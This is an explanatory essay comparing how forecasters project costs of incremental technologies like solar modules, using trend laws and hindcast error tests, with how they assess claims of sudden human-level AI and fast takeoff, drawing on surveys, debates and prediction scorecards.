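# How forecasters assess claims of sudden human-level AI and projections for incremental technologies

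## Two kinds of claim about future technology

Technology forecasters estimate when a technology will reach a given price, level of performance or extent of use. Most of their work deals with incremental technologies, such as solar panels, batteries and computer chips, which already work, are on sale or close to it, and have a measurable record of improvement. A smaller and far more contentious part deals with human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some forecasters think AI will go from roughly that level to far beyond it in months, while others expect it to improve and spread over decades, much as electricity did.

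Solar modules are an example of an incremental technology. In 2013 a module, the panel without its mounting and wiring, cost about 82 cents per watt of capacity. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) projected that the price would keep falling by roughly 10% a year, to around 15 cents in 2030. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

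The AI example comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that maintains a simulation of AI progress. In the December 2025 write-up, *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated how long it will take to get from an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Lifland gave a 30% chance that the gap will be less than a year and a 60% chance that it will be less than three years. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence fell within months of each other in 2027.

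### The two forecasts compared

Both forecasts attach a probability to a stated outcome, so on paper they look alike. The support under the numbers is very different.

| | Solar module price in 2030 | Coding automation to superintelligence in under a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past series | 33 years of module prices | None for the outcome itself, several for related quantities |
| Working example | In use since 1958 | None for superintelligence, disputed for human-level AI |
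| Scoring | Look up the price | Needs an agreed test of "virtually all cognitive tasks" |
| Comparable cases | 53 technologies | No completed case |

AI does have data series, and the AI Futures Project starts from one of them, the research group METR's measurements of the time horizon in coding. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters extend that series and then guess what horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff. They have no series to extend beyond that point, because no AI has yet taken over AI research from people. They base only some of the model's parameters on data and call the rest "intuitive guesses". Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo has less confidence in the model's estimate of the speed of progress after the coding milestone than in its date for the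 milestone.

Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that nobody can cleanly settle whether human-level AI has arrived. Prediction platforms get round this by writing concrete criteria, but these are narrower than the general idea and easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably too early for human-level AI in the broader sense. Lifland's milestone is even harder to score, because there is no agreed scale for judging whether one skill gap is twice another across nearly all mental work.

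Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts, in which a forecaster makes a prediction for a past date from only the data available before it. They made more than 6,000 across their 53 technologies and measured the errors. Nobody can do this for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the nearest substitute is historical analogy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) examines seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds no true singularity among them, meaning a break so complete that existing trends and institutions stopped being a guide. But one author picked the seven by hand, and one of them, the Black Death, was not a technology. The cases illustrate a view of history rather than provide a base rate, which is how often an event has happened within a defined class of comparable cases.

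The 5% and the 30% are therefore different kinds of number, though none of this shows that the AI forecast is wrong. The 5% comes from an error formula that two researchers checked against thousands of past forecast errors, while the 30% is what a well-informed person believes after running a model he only partly trusts and adjusting the result.

### What counts as human-level

The industry usually calls human-level AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but the term has no agreed threshold. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in circulation. OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match or exceed the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI on ten areas of cognition drawn from psychology. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27%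 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and refers to any AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Surveys of researchers mostly use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has had two meanings. An older survey defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Later, larger surveys define it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone could reasonably expect machines to meet the second definition decades after the first.

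The wording of a milestone has a large effect on forecast dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, but for "full automation of labor", which sounds much the same, it was 2116. That 69-year gap is about five times the 13 years by which the HLMI date had moved closer since the 2022 survey.

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs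 until 2045 could both be right. But software spreads faster than electric motors, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the lags will be the same.

Rephrasing even a narrow milestone can change what counts as reaching it. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes the coding milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is arguably a lower bar than an AI that does everything the engineers do, because a company might make that choice while its engineers were still doing useful work that no AI could take over.

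### Four meanings of "sudden"

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will exist. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. People who argue over whether AI will arrive "suddenly" may be thinking of the timeline or the speed of takeoff, which are separate questions, and they can use the word in at least four senses.

A discontinuity is a jump ahead of the earlier trend. Forecasters measure its size by how many years of earlier progress it equals. For example, if solar module prices fell overnight to the level the trend gives for ten years from now, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Progress doesn't have to stay fast afterwards for the jump to count.

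"Sudden" can also mean that takeoff takes little calendar time. AI Impacts, a research group, reports the scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On that scale Lifland's "under a year" could easily be a moderate takeoff, although almost anyone today would call it fast. Forecasters also measure different periods. Tom Davidson's study of takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%, so much of that period comes before human-level AI. Forecasters also disagree about how capable AI must be at the end of a takeoff. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* requires a system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive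 task, while *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), refers to something more capable than large organisations of people.

Other writers look for suddenness in the economy. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double; doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. Even in a "slow" takeoff, then, the economy would grow several times faster than it does now before its first one-year doubling. The definition also leaves room for a third view, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff", that world output will never double within a year.

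The last meaning is surprise. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, which it treats as how well observers could have predicted the next step from the existing trend. This depends on who is watching. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, illustrates this with graphs of physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. In her fast scenario, AI improves enormously over some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. A graph of the AI's abilities over the same years would be steep but smooth. People inside the AI companies would be less surprised because they would be watching that curve, while everyone else would notice the jump in physical technology.

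AI progress can be continuous and still very fast. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over and reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year, without any discontinuity in progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it. A discontinuous takeoff can also be slow. A new method might put AI ten years ahead of trend in one step, after which progress returns to its old pace and takeoff lasts for decades.

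The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* includes a poll on replacement terms, including smooth and sharp, long and short, and predictable and unpredictable. Each pair matches a different one of the meanings above, so adopting a single replacement would not have removed much of the ambiguity.

### Early or late, gradual or abrupt

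"Human-level AI by 2030" is a claim about when the technology will arrive, not how suddenly it will change things. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now combine a very early date for AGI with a very slow takeoff, in which the systems arrive within a few years and then raise economic growth by half a percentage point, or merely keep it from falling. It is just as coherent to expect a late date and a fast takeoff. If human-level AI needs one missing idea and nobody finds it until 2070, computing power might by then be so plentiful that the first working system could improve very quickly.

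Lifland's adjustments to his model's forecasts show that timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions. He moved the model's median timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and shortages of training data. He also adjusted toward a faster takeoff, raising the chance that it takes under a year from 26% to 30%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

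When AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be are separate questions, but their answers are related. Cotra notes that anyone who expects a slow takeoff will probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science, because the same frictions apply to both. The definition of AGI also affects both answers. Cotra thinks people with the shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder form of AGI. A milder AGI would arrive earlier and be further from superintelligence, so a loose definition makes the timeline look shorter and the takeoff look longer.

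### A product with a record

The solar forecast and the AI forecast used to differ more sharply, because solar modules were already for sale while nothing on the market resembled human-level AI. Companies now sell general-purpose AI, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Researchers continually measure such systems. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats that include moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and they consider the likely form of human-level AI "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". The old claim that human-level AI has no visible precursor is therefore in dispute, and the answer depends on whether present systems count as prototypes of it.

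Sarma and colleagues, writing in the same year, still call AGI unprecedented and say historical analogies have limited value. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Today's systems may well be early versions of human-level AI, and if so, they are evidence about when it will arrive. They are much weaker evidence about the length of takeoff, because takeoff is supposed to be short once AI does AI research without people, and Genewein and colleagues judge that this process has "only just begun". Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be a single great step. If progress keeps accelerating past human level, they expect a series of large changes across science and technology, so no single date would mark a sudden change.

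Forecasters assess claims like these using the price and performance records of existing technologies, working prototypes, and counts of how often a technology has jumped ahead of its trend. For AI, they also use theoretical arguments about sudden arrival, growth models in which AI speeds up its own research, and measurements of current systems. They gather opinion from surveys and prediction platforms, and check forecasts whose dates have passed to get some idea of how far to trust any of this evidence.

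## Price and performance records of existing technologies

Coal, nuclear power and solar panels all produce electricity, but their prices have changed very differently. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no overall trend. Nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times more expensive since the first commercial plant opened in 1956. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and by 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of roughly 2,330. To test whether such trends can be relied on to continue, Farmer and Lafond measured the errors a forecaster would have made, across many technologies, by assuming that they would.

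### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters mostly describe falling costs with one of two formulas. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that computing power per dollar was growing exponentially, as Scientific American recounts. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

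Here p(t) is the cost of one unit after t years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. For solar modules, μ is about −0.10, so costs fall by just under 10% a year. For transistors it is about −0.50, a fall of nearly 40% a year, and for Japanese beer it is about −0.03.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright pointed out that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. In his formula the cost depends on Z, the total number of units ever made:

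p = p(1) × Z^ω

Each doubling of cumulative production Z multiplies the cost by 2^ω, where ω is negative. For solar modules ω is about −0.38, so the price falls by about 23% with each doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Under Moore's law, a technology gets cheaper over time regardless of how much is produced, while under Wright's law, progress stops if production stops. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because Wright's law becomes Moore's law, with μ = ωr, when cumulative production grows at a steady rate r. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) reports all three quantities for solar modules. Cumulative production grew at a rate of r = 0.318 a year and ω was −0.380, which gives μ = −0.121, the same as the price trend measured directly.

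### From a trend to a forecast

Real prices deviate from any such curve, and forecasters have to decide how to treat the deviations. One option is to fit a line to the logarithms of past prices and treat each deviation from it as temporary. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using the cost of electricity from home solar systems between 1977 and 2009. More expensive materials had raised the cost in the last few years of the data, so their forecast for the next year drops sharply back to the line.

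Farmer and Lafond treat the shocks as permanent instead. If y is the logarithm of the price, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where n(t) is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The forecast starts from the latest price, wherever that happens to be, and adds the average yearly change once for each year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, that gives

forecast of y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ

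The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes. The prices in the middle cancel out of that average, leaving only the first and the last. A record that begins or ends in an unusual year will therefore give a misleading trend.

There are two reasons why the forecast goes wrong. Each future year brings a new shock, and the shocks accumulate. The estimate of μ is also a little off, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. The expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's own yearly volatility squared, is

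(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m comes from the error in estimating the trend. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the volatility from the same short record. A longer record reduces the trend error but not the uncertainty from future shocks. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket is 100 with five yearly changes in the record and about 32 with 33 of them. It would still be 20 if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly, because the shocks would remain.

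### Testing the error formula

Many of the price series have only 15 or 20 points, far too few to test the formula on one technology at a time. Dividing each forecast error by the technology's volatility, and by the growth in error that the formula gives for a forecast of that length, puts all the errors on the same scale, so errors for transistors and styrene can be pooled. For their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond took every possible starting year in each series, used only the latest six years of prices available at that point, and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead.

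The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied, partly because a year of fast price change tends to follow another fast year. After the researchers added a correlation parameter, θ, and set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every span. They chose 0.63 to produce this match, so the match in the overall size of the errors is not independent evidence for the model. But the same value had to fit 20 different spans, and it could easily have failed to. The correlations they measured in the individual series averaged only about 0.25, a value that their tests rejected, and they doubt that any single value is right for every technology.

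Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to check this. Dropping a random half of the technologies did not change the pattern of errors.

The choice of technologies is a bigger worry. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged significance from each complete record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. So the test covers technologies that turned out to keep improving, and it probably understates the risk that one improving today will stall. The sample is also lopsided, because a large share of the series are for industrial chemicals, from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in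 1972.

### The solar forecast in numbers

Farmer and Lafond forecast solar module prices starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of the price, with a mean (μ) of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and set the autocorrelation parameter θ to 0.63. At that mean rate, the logarithm should fall by 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030, which multiplies the price by 0.18 and gives their central forecast of 15 cents per watt.

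The calculation of the spread starts with the bracket, which equals 25.8 when τ = 17 and m = 33. The correlation between years raises that to about 47. Multiplying by 0.15 squared and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.03 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.8 in price. The 2030 price therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being between 5 and 42 cents, and a 95% chance of being between 2 cents and $1.18. The chance of a price of 82 cents or more is 5% because 82 cents is 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast.

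The 5% probability is sensitive to θ. The same calculation gives about 1% with no correlation between years (θ = 0) and about 3% with θ = 0.25. So even for a technology with a good record and a tested formula, one hard-to-measure parameter can change the probability of an unusual outcome several-fold. The central forecast of 15 cents doesn't depend on θ.

The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar that costs a third as much in 2013 and does not get cheaper on average. If solar's price falls 10% a year, closing the threefold gap takes 11 years, so solar's chance of being cheaper reaches 50% in about 2024. If the rival's price is volatile, the range of plausible dates widens but the midpoint does not change.

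### Does it matter which law a forecaster uses?

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to test six proposed laws on 62 technologies, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. One of the six, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, performed much like the original.

| Proposed law | What the cost depends on | Forecasting performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best |
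| Moore | Time | Close behind, somewhat worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was left out of the final comparison. Its extra parameter had led it to fit noise. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws.

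Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. It still did only slightly better, because cumulative production is a running total that smooths out booms and slumps. If production grows by 10% a year on average, the yearly growth of the total varies less than a quarter as much as the growth of production itself. The total then grows at a nearly constant rate, so using it adds little to a forecast based on the date alone.

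The difference matters when somebody deliberately changes production. If making more solar panels causes them to get cheaper, a government can lower their price by buying more of them. But lower prices also increase sales, which explains part of the relationship between price and production, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link. RethinkX, a think tank, describes a study of a case in which falling costs were not driving production. About half the fall in cost in that case was associated with rising cumulative production and half with other factors that changed over time.

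Other methods have not clearly beaten these simple ones. Many forecasters use S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. In *Beyond S-curves* (2022), Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues found that S-curves were mostly about as accurate as a standard statistical model for time series, and they recommend the statistical model because it is simpler. Their neural network did no better than the other methods on established technologies, but on emerging ones its average error was 18% lower than that of the next best method. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a comparison in which no model was best on every data set.

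Cost projections can also depend heavily on assumptions about how learning spreads. *The structure of technological learning* applies several defensible versions of the learning curve to electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Manufacturers might learn from all electrolysers worldwide, for example, or mainly from those of their own type or region. The resulting projections differ materially even with the same learning rate. The error formula omits this uncertainty because it assumes that one model is correct.

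### Experts against trend models

Forecasters can estimate future costs by extending a price record or by asking experts for a range. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They checked existing expert forecasts, and forecasts from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, against actual costs in 2019. The central model forecast was closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

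The experts' main problem seems to have been overconfidence. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030 across ten technologies and found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. The problem also occurs outside energy. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites retrospective reviews in which real values too often fell outside experts' ranges. Social pressure may also play a part. Gambhir, a researcher who studies cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

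For five of the six technologies, both the experts' and the models' central forecasts of 2019 costs were too high. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the work, adds that a comparison of six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that models are better in general. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many of the projections used in energy planning are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

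Experts seem to do better when the question is easier to judge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a method for technologies with little history. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised for each site, then used past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. These results are encouraging, but the method still needs earlier technologies that have both ratings and cost records.

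### Where trends and experts have failed

Nuclear power is the best-known failure of expert forecasting in this field. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond cite it as a warning that shared information, herding and vested interests can bias experts. Once there was a record of nuclear costs, extrapolating their upward trend would have avoided much of the error. This method could not have helped anyone decide whether to build the first plants, because there was no record yet.

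Cost trends can also reverse. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades and then began to rise in about 1980, so a forecaster who extended the curve from there would have got the direction wrong. A steep fall in the cost of one component can also make forecasts for the whole technology far too optimistic. Even if coal-fired stations became cheap to build again, coal power couldn't become very cheap, because fuel makes up about 40% of its cost and shows no downward trend. Solar power has a milder version of this problem, because mounting, wiring and installation have got cheaper more slowly than the modules.

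Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately, but several occurred in their data, so the measured errors and the error bars based on them already allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency. They don't allow for a break much larger than any in the sample. They also don't show what happens when one cause moves a whole group of technologies in the same direction, as in the energy sector before 2019.

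Forecasters can also predict a technology's price well but its use badly. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it would supply about 20% of world energy consumption by 2027. They gave no error estimate for this figure and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. Quartz reported that adoption of renewable energy lagged while costs fell faster than experts had forecast.

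### Can a claim of sudden human-level AI meet the requirements?

A forecast of this kind requires a unit whose meaning stays the same over time, a series of measurements in that unit, and other technologies similar enough to show how large forecast errors usually are. Nagy and colleagues limited their database to technologies that kept the same functional unit and had at least ten years of price and production data with no gaps.

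Choosing a unit of measurement is difficult even for ordinary products. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 1960 and 2010, but a television set was not, and Farmer and Lafond say they would have had little data left if they had dropped every doubtful case. AI has usable units for particular abilities, such as the time horizon in coding, but none for human-level ability as a whole. Forecasters could still apply the method used to compare solar with its cheaper rival to a single kind of task. If one scale measured both AI and people on that task, they could treat human performance as fixed and use the AI trend to forecast when AI would match it, with error bars that reflect the uncertainty. Turning that into a forecast of human-level AI would require a further argument that success at the task carries over to everything else.

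The hindcasts used only six years of data each time, so forecasters can work with a short series, although it makes the forecast range much wider. Fast-moving technologies also have wider ranges, because the technologies that improved fastest among the 53 were also the most volatile. The yearly volatility of DNA sequencing costs was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for solar modules. Trends fitted to AI capability can therefore support a rough timeline if the ranges are wide enough.

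Takeoff has no series at all, and the error formula needs at least four yearly changes before it gives a finite answer.

The method's central assumption also conflicts with a fast takeoff, because the random walk has a constant drift and a fast takeoff would change the drift dramatically. The model is still only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, since it assumes that shocks follow a bell curve with the spread seen in ordinary years. For solar modules, getting ten years ahead of trend within one year would be a shock of nearly seven standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model. A count of real jumps is better evidence of how often they happen. Constant drift is also a doubtful assumption for computing. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a fair approximation only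 for spans of 50 years or less.

The last requirement is a set of comparable technologies. Farmer and Lafond call it a bold assumption that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, but their hindcasts support it reasonably well for the products they tested. Present-day AI might fit the pattern too, and researchers can check this by running hindcasts on measurements of AI. An AI that improves itself would differ from all 53 technologies. Engineers use computers to design better computers, but none of the technologies took over the work of improving itself from people.

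Without a price or performance record, forecasters rely much more on expert judgement, which CMCC describes as often the only source of estimates for emerging technologies. In the energy forecasts, experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power and overestimated the cost of solar power, so there is no simple correction for errors in their judgement.

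## What a working prototype tells a forecaster

A prototype is a working example of a technology that performs the intended function, however poorly or expensively. It can exist decades before there is any record of the technology's price. Prototypes matter to claims of sudden human-level AI because people who doubt those claims expect poor versions to appear first, probably years earlier. People who believe the claims think the poor versions might have almost no effect on the world, or that nobody will recognise them as prototypes.

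### Does the first version matter?

In September 2021 several AI researchers debated these questions by text chat, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the transcripts. In one, a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the argument about prototypes started when Christiano said the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it was important. Improvement on that scale usually takes a lot of work, and more people join in as the returns grow, until the invention becomes an industry. The Wrights had so few competitors partly because a first aeroplane was worth so little.

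If that is the normal pattern, forecasters should get some warning. Before AI transforms the economy, there should be mediocre but useful AI, a large industry selling it, and a fairly clear idea of how to improve it. Christiano thought in 2021 that deep learning, the neural network training method behind today's AI, already looked like such an industry. Even the atomic bomb, which he treated as the extreme case of a sudden advance, took the Manhattan Project years and the equivalent of tens of billions of dollars.

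Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that a technology can be nearly complete and still nearly worthless, like a driverless car that handles 99% of road situations. He also argued that 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism would not deliver even 10% of the impact. If human-level AI has a threshold like that, sales of earlier products are a poor guide to what happens once somebody crosses it. Christiano disagreed about the AI of the time. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was limited mainly by being "really dumb" and much less by gaps in what it covered.

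In a second discussion, with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that a new technology can take forecasters by surprise. He imagined an alien telling somebody in 1800 that unknown physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with a bomb. Studying the first steam engine or telescope would hardly have helped that person predict how powerful the bomb would be, or whether building it would take a nation or one eccentric. The real bomb needed rare materials and a huge engineering project, but Bensinger attributed this to the bomb's physics rather than to a general law of invention. With different physics, one person might have worked it out in private, much as Andrew Wiles worked secretly for seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

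Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought forecasters who don't know the physics should start from how inventions usually turn out. If one technology in twenty had a sudden large effect, he would give the next one about a 5% chance and change that estimate only on learning something specific about it. Learning that a bomb will use "entirely new physics" should raise the estimate. Shah knew of nothing comparable about AI, because he saw no reason to think the human brain is different in kind from an artificial neural network. Bensinger didn't think other technologies were the right starting point, since human intelligence has already taken over the world once.

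Holden Karnofsky, who also took part, worried that Bensinger's reasoning would support too many other claims. Many start-ups say they are about to revolutionise an industry, and their claims also depend on physical facts that outsiders can't check. Karnofsky didn't see how to give a sudden jump in AI more than a 5% chance without doing the same for all of the start-ups' claims.

That disagreement is about whether general intelligence needs a new principle, and the history of aeroplanes or bombs will not settle it. Richard Ngo made the more modest suggestion that past inventions are evidence about how much effort and insight progress takes, and how people misjudge it, even if flight and intelligence have nothing else in common.

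### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

Writers who warn that AI could arrive with little notice often cite Wilbur Wright. In a quotation listed in Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, he confessed that in 1901 he told his brother Orville "that man would not fly for fifty years". They flew two years later. As far as the quotation shows, nobody wrote the remark down in 1901. Wilbur recalled it later to explain why he no longer trusted his predictions.

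The brothers' records make the gloom understandable. They arrived at Kitty Hawk in July 1901 with a larger glider and made between 50 and 100 flights that summer, according to a timeline in the Library of Congress' *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*. They were using wing design data from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, that turned out to be wrong. *The Wrights*, a Library of Congress exhibition page, credits their discovery of the error with leading to the breakthrough glider of 1902. So Wilbur was probably at his most pessimistic shortly before the work that solved the problem. He seems to have doubted when flight would come more than whether it could. In 1900 he had told the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

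The story shows that the person with perhaps the best information in the world can be wrong by decades about something he is about to do himself. It doesn't show a jump in performance, since the first flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the longest of the day lasted 59 seconds (Library of Congress, 2017). Hardly anyone noticed. The Library of Congress (2023) explains that "flight" was a tricky term at the time, and Lilienthal was already internationally famous as the "flying man". So people in 1903 could disagree about whether a prototype existed, much as people disagree about AI now.

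In early 1939, just after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take seriously the possibility of a chain reaction, in which each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, said ten per cent. In December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor.

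This too is a recollection, from the man who won the argument. Fermi also allowed a 10% chance, and events that a good forecaster puts at 10% should happen one time in ten, so a single case can't show that his judgement was poor. His doubt didn't have to last long, because experiments in New York had found by March 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons. Building the reactor then took more than three years and a large team, and it first ran at about half a watt. Like the Flyer, it proved a principle long before reactors became a useful source of power, whereas the first atomic bomb could destroy a city.

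People retell both stories because the expert was too pessimistic. They rarely retell roughly accurate forecasts that something was fifty years away, so a forecaster can't use these stories to estimate how often insiders miss something imminent. The stories are a good reason not to treat an expert's doubts as proof that a first demonstration is far off, but they give no reason to expect that demonstration to change much.

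### Driverless cars and the opposite mistake

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that did about 98% of its own steering, while they worked the pedals. By 2017 the car industry had far better prototypes, and its executives were confident. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reproduces 20 of their predictions about driverless cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. Even with working cars and plenty of test data, the executives were too optimistic, the opposite of Wilbur Wright's error.

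Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT and later founded robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He dates each event "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He adds comments beside the original predictions and dates without changing either.

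| Brooks's 2018 prediction | Date he gave | Position in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of stops in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in five cities |
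| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | 10.5% in the best quarter |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 | No demonstration |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up pretty well but were, overall, a little too optimistic. He admits he was lucky with the date for the next big thing and had no idea it would be language models. A year before he scored that prediction, he expected the next big thing to be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

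Brooks could be accused of grading his taxi prediction too generously. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't treat that as a plain miss, because people working remotely help the cars when they get stuck. He has a separate grade, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to have happened but rely on human help that the companies don't disclose. His reasoning has some merit, since in 2018 most people took "driverless" to mean that no human would be involved. But a passenger who completes a trip with nobody at the wheel could reasonably say that his prediction was eight years off.

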